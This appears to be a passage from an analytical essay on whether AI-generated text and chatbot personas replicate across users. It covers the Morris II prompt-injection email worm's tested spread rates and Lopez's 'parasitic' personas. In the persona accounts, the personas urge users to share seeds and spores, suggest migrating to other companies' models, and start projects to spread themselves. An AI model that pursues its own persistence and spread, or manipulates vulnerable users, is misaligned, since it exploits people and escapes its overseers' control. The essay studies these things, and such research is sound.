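Evidence from outside Moltbook consists largely of tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews Morris II, a 2024 email worm that its creators tested on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over 20 hops, the worm's success rate stayed near 100 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The review calls this a demonstration of feasibility and says no one had observed the worm on public email systems. *AgentWorm* predicts slower spread and fewer successes per hop in real networks than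 in its tests. OpenAI had seen no prompts like GPT-Red's in real incidents, but there may have been cases elsewhere.

### Personas that people saved and shared

A set of chatbot personas that people maintained may be the closest thing to a long-lived lineage outside the laboratory. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Psychosis was the exception. More often, a user announced that a persona had "awakened" in ChatGPT and then began posting its writings about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness.

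Users passed on two kinds of text. A "seed" was a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this type in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few in GPT-5, and about half worked. A "spore" was a longer description of one persona that let its user bring that persona back in a new chat. Most users kept their spores to themselves, but some published them. Users also often moved personas to other companies' models, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion.

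CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which summarises Lopez's findings, reports that in about 30 per cent of cases the persona began a project, such as spreading seeds or spores. Users also pasted one chatbot's words into replies to another, and one user joked on Reddit, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

Spores are good evidence that a text can return after a context reset outside a laboratory. But a spore that one person reloads every day for a year is still a single copy with many re-entries. For a lineage to grow, a seed has to produce a persona whose user shares another seed, and that seed has to work for someone else. Lopez describes people doing each of these things. However, users don't usually say in public posts where they found a seed, and Lopez found only a few transcripts, so it is hard to connect these steps into a single lineage.

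The sample also includes only people who posted in public and whose posts fitted a recognisable pattern. It leaves out people who used a persona privately and those who saw a seed and ignored it. Without them, nobody can work out R, the number of new users each user recruited. Lopez has loosely estimated that 2,000 to 10,000 people were affected, but that total doesn't give R.

### Copies or fresh starts

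Many of these personas may not have come from seeds. Lopez thought that GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced them unprompted, although most models would produce them if a user tried to get them.

Models can even produce text that looks like a seed without reading one. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on writing by a "bliss" persona, then had it continue openings on neutral subjects, such as a teenager winning a science competition. One of the resulting documents was about "the Spiral" and contained the line "Please share this text". The training had put this tendency into the weights, so the model needed no seed in its context. Someone who found several such documents online might mistake them for copies of one another.

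Lopez also suspected that the personas were related to what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which tended towards such themes when talking to themselves. If so, several models tend towards these themes, so finding them in two places doesn't show that text passed between those places.

The timing is consistent with either a change in the model or exponential spread. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The rise came just after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, which suggests that the model had become more likely to produce the personas. But exponential spread would also produce few cases at first and many later. If one case in mid-January had led to two a week later, and the number had kept doubling every week, there would have been about 2,000 new cases a week by early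 April.

ChatGPT's ability to draw on past chats could have helped the personas last, and users said it did. But OpenAI released this feature on 10 April, after the rise had begun. Lopez considered whether OpenAI had been testing it earlier, but doubted that such a test would have been large enough to explain the rise.

A controlled test could compare seeds with newly written prompts on the same mystical subjects. If both brought out the personas equally often, the seeds' exact wording would matter little. Researchers could also look for accidental details that spread from one user's seed to other people's, such as a misspelt name, because a model writing a seed from scratch would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

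### The decline and the retirement of GPT-4o

In December 2025, Lopez went back to the original cases and found that only about half were still active. A moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about AI risk, later estimated, without counting, that the forum was receiving between a third and a half as many submissions of this kind as before.

A follow-up of the same cases can only show a decline, because it leaves out anyone who started later. Some users would also have lost interest whatever the model did. The moderator's impression could include newcomers, but it covers only one forum, and enthusiasts may have moved to forums of their own.

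Many people link the decline to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back for paying users after protests. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes one user who said they had lost their "only friend". OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026, and Sam Clemente's *GPT-4o Is Dead* (2026) welcomed the decision.

Half of Lopez's cases had gone quiet by December, two months before the model's final retirement, so the retirement can't explain them. The first removal might, because users who didn't pay never got the model back. Lopez noticed in 2025 that many of the original accounts had stopped posting a month or two earlier, and attributed much of this to OpenAI's decision. Newer models may also have encouraged fewer personas. In a test reported by the BBC in May 2026, GPT-5.2 and Claude were more likely to steer users away from delusional thinking.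 But the Human Line Project, a support group, had also heard from people who had mental health crises with the latest models. Delusions and spiral personas overlap only partly, so neither observation establishes what happened to the personas.

Even if GPT-4o's removal did cause the decline, it could have either stopped new personas from arising independently or ended a lineage that depended on the model. Spores could help distinguish these explanations, because a saved persona that kept spreading through other companies' models after February 2026 would show that its text could persist without GPT-4o.

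### Whether distinct strains appeared

*Persona Parasitology* predicted that specialised strains of personas would appear by late 2026. Some should maintain long relationships with their users while others burn out quickly, and some should suit Reddit while others suit Discord. The essay said that if the personas instead still had the same style, behaviour and audience, selection was probably weak, and that if individual personas spread by several routes at once, parasitology was a poor guide to them.

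Lopez's cases from 2025 already showed some of that mixing. A single user and persona might publish seeds, save spores, start a forum and write manifestos intended for the training data of future models. But the prediction took these cases as its starting point and was about what would happen next.

The later observations don't test it, because Lopez and the moderator reported how much activity remained but not what kind it was. A fair test would require collecting cases in late 2026 the same way as in 2025, then sorting them by how they spread and how long users stayed with them. It would also have to account for changes in the models and differences between them. If Reddit users mostly used one company's chatbot and Discord users another's, the personas on the two sites could differ without any selection.

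Even a clear failure would be weak evidence about context resets, because rare personas have few chances to form strains, and these personas seem to have become rarer. With 1,000 hosts and one generation a week, a variant that started in one host would need to infect about 30 per cent more new hosts than its rivals to take over within a year.

A shared style would also be hard to interpret. According to the essay, spirals and alchemical symbols should change more readily than the urge to continue existing or to spread seeds, because symbols matter less to transmission. But similar themes appeared in the virus-chain prompts before any selection, and Papadopoulos and colleagues noted that they resembled Lopez's personas. If spirals are still common in late 2026, the models may just keep inventing them.
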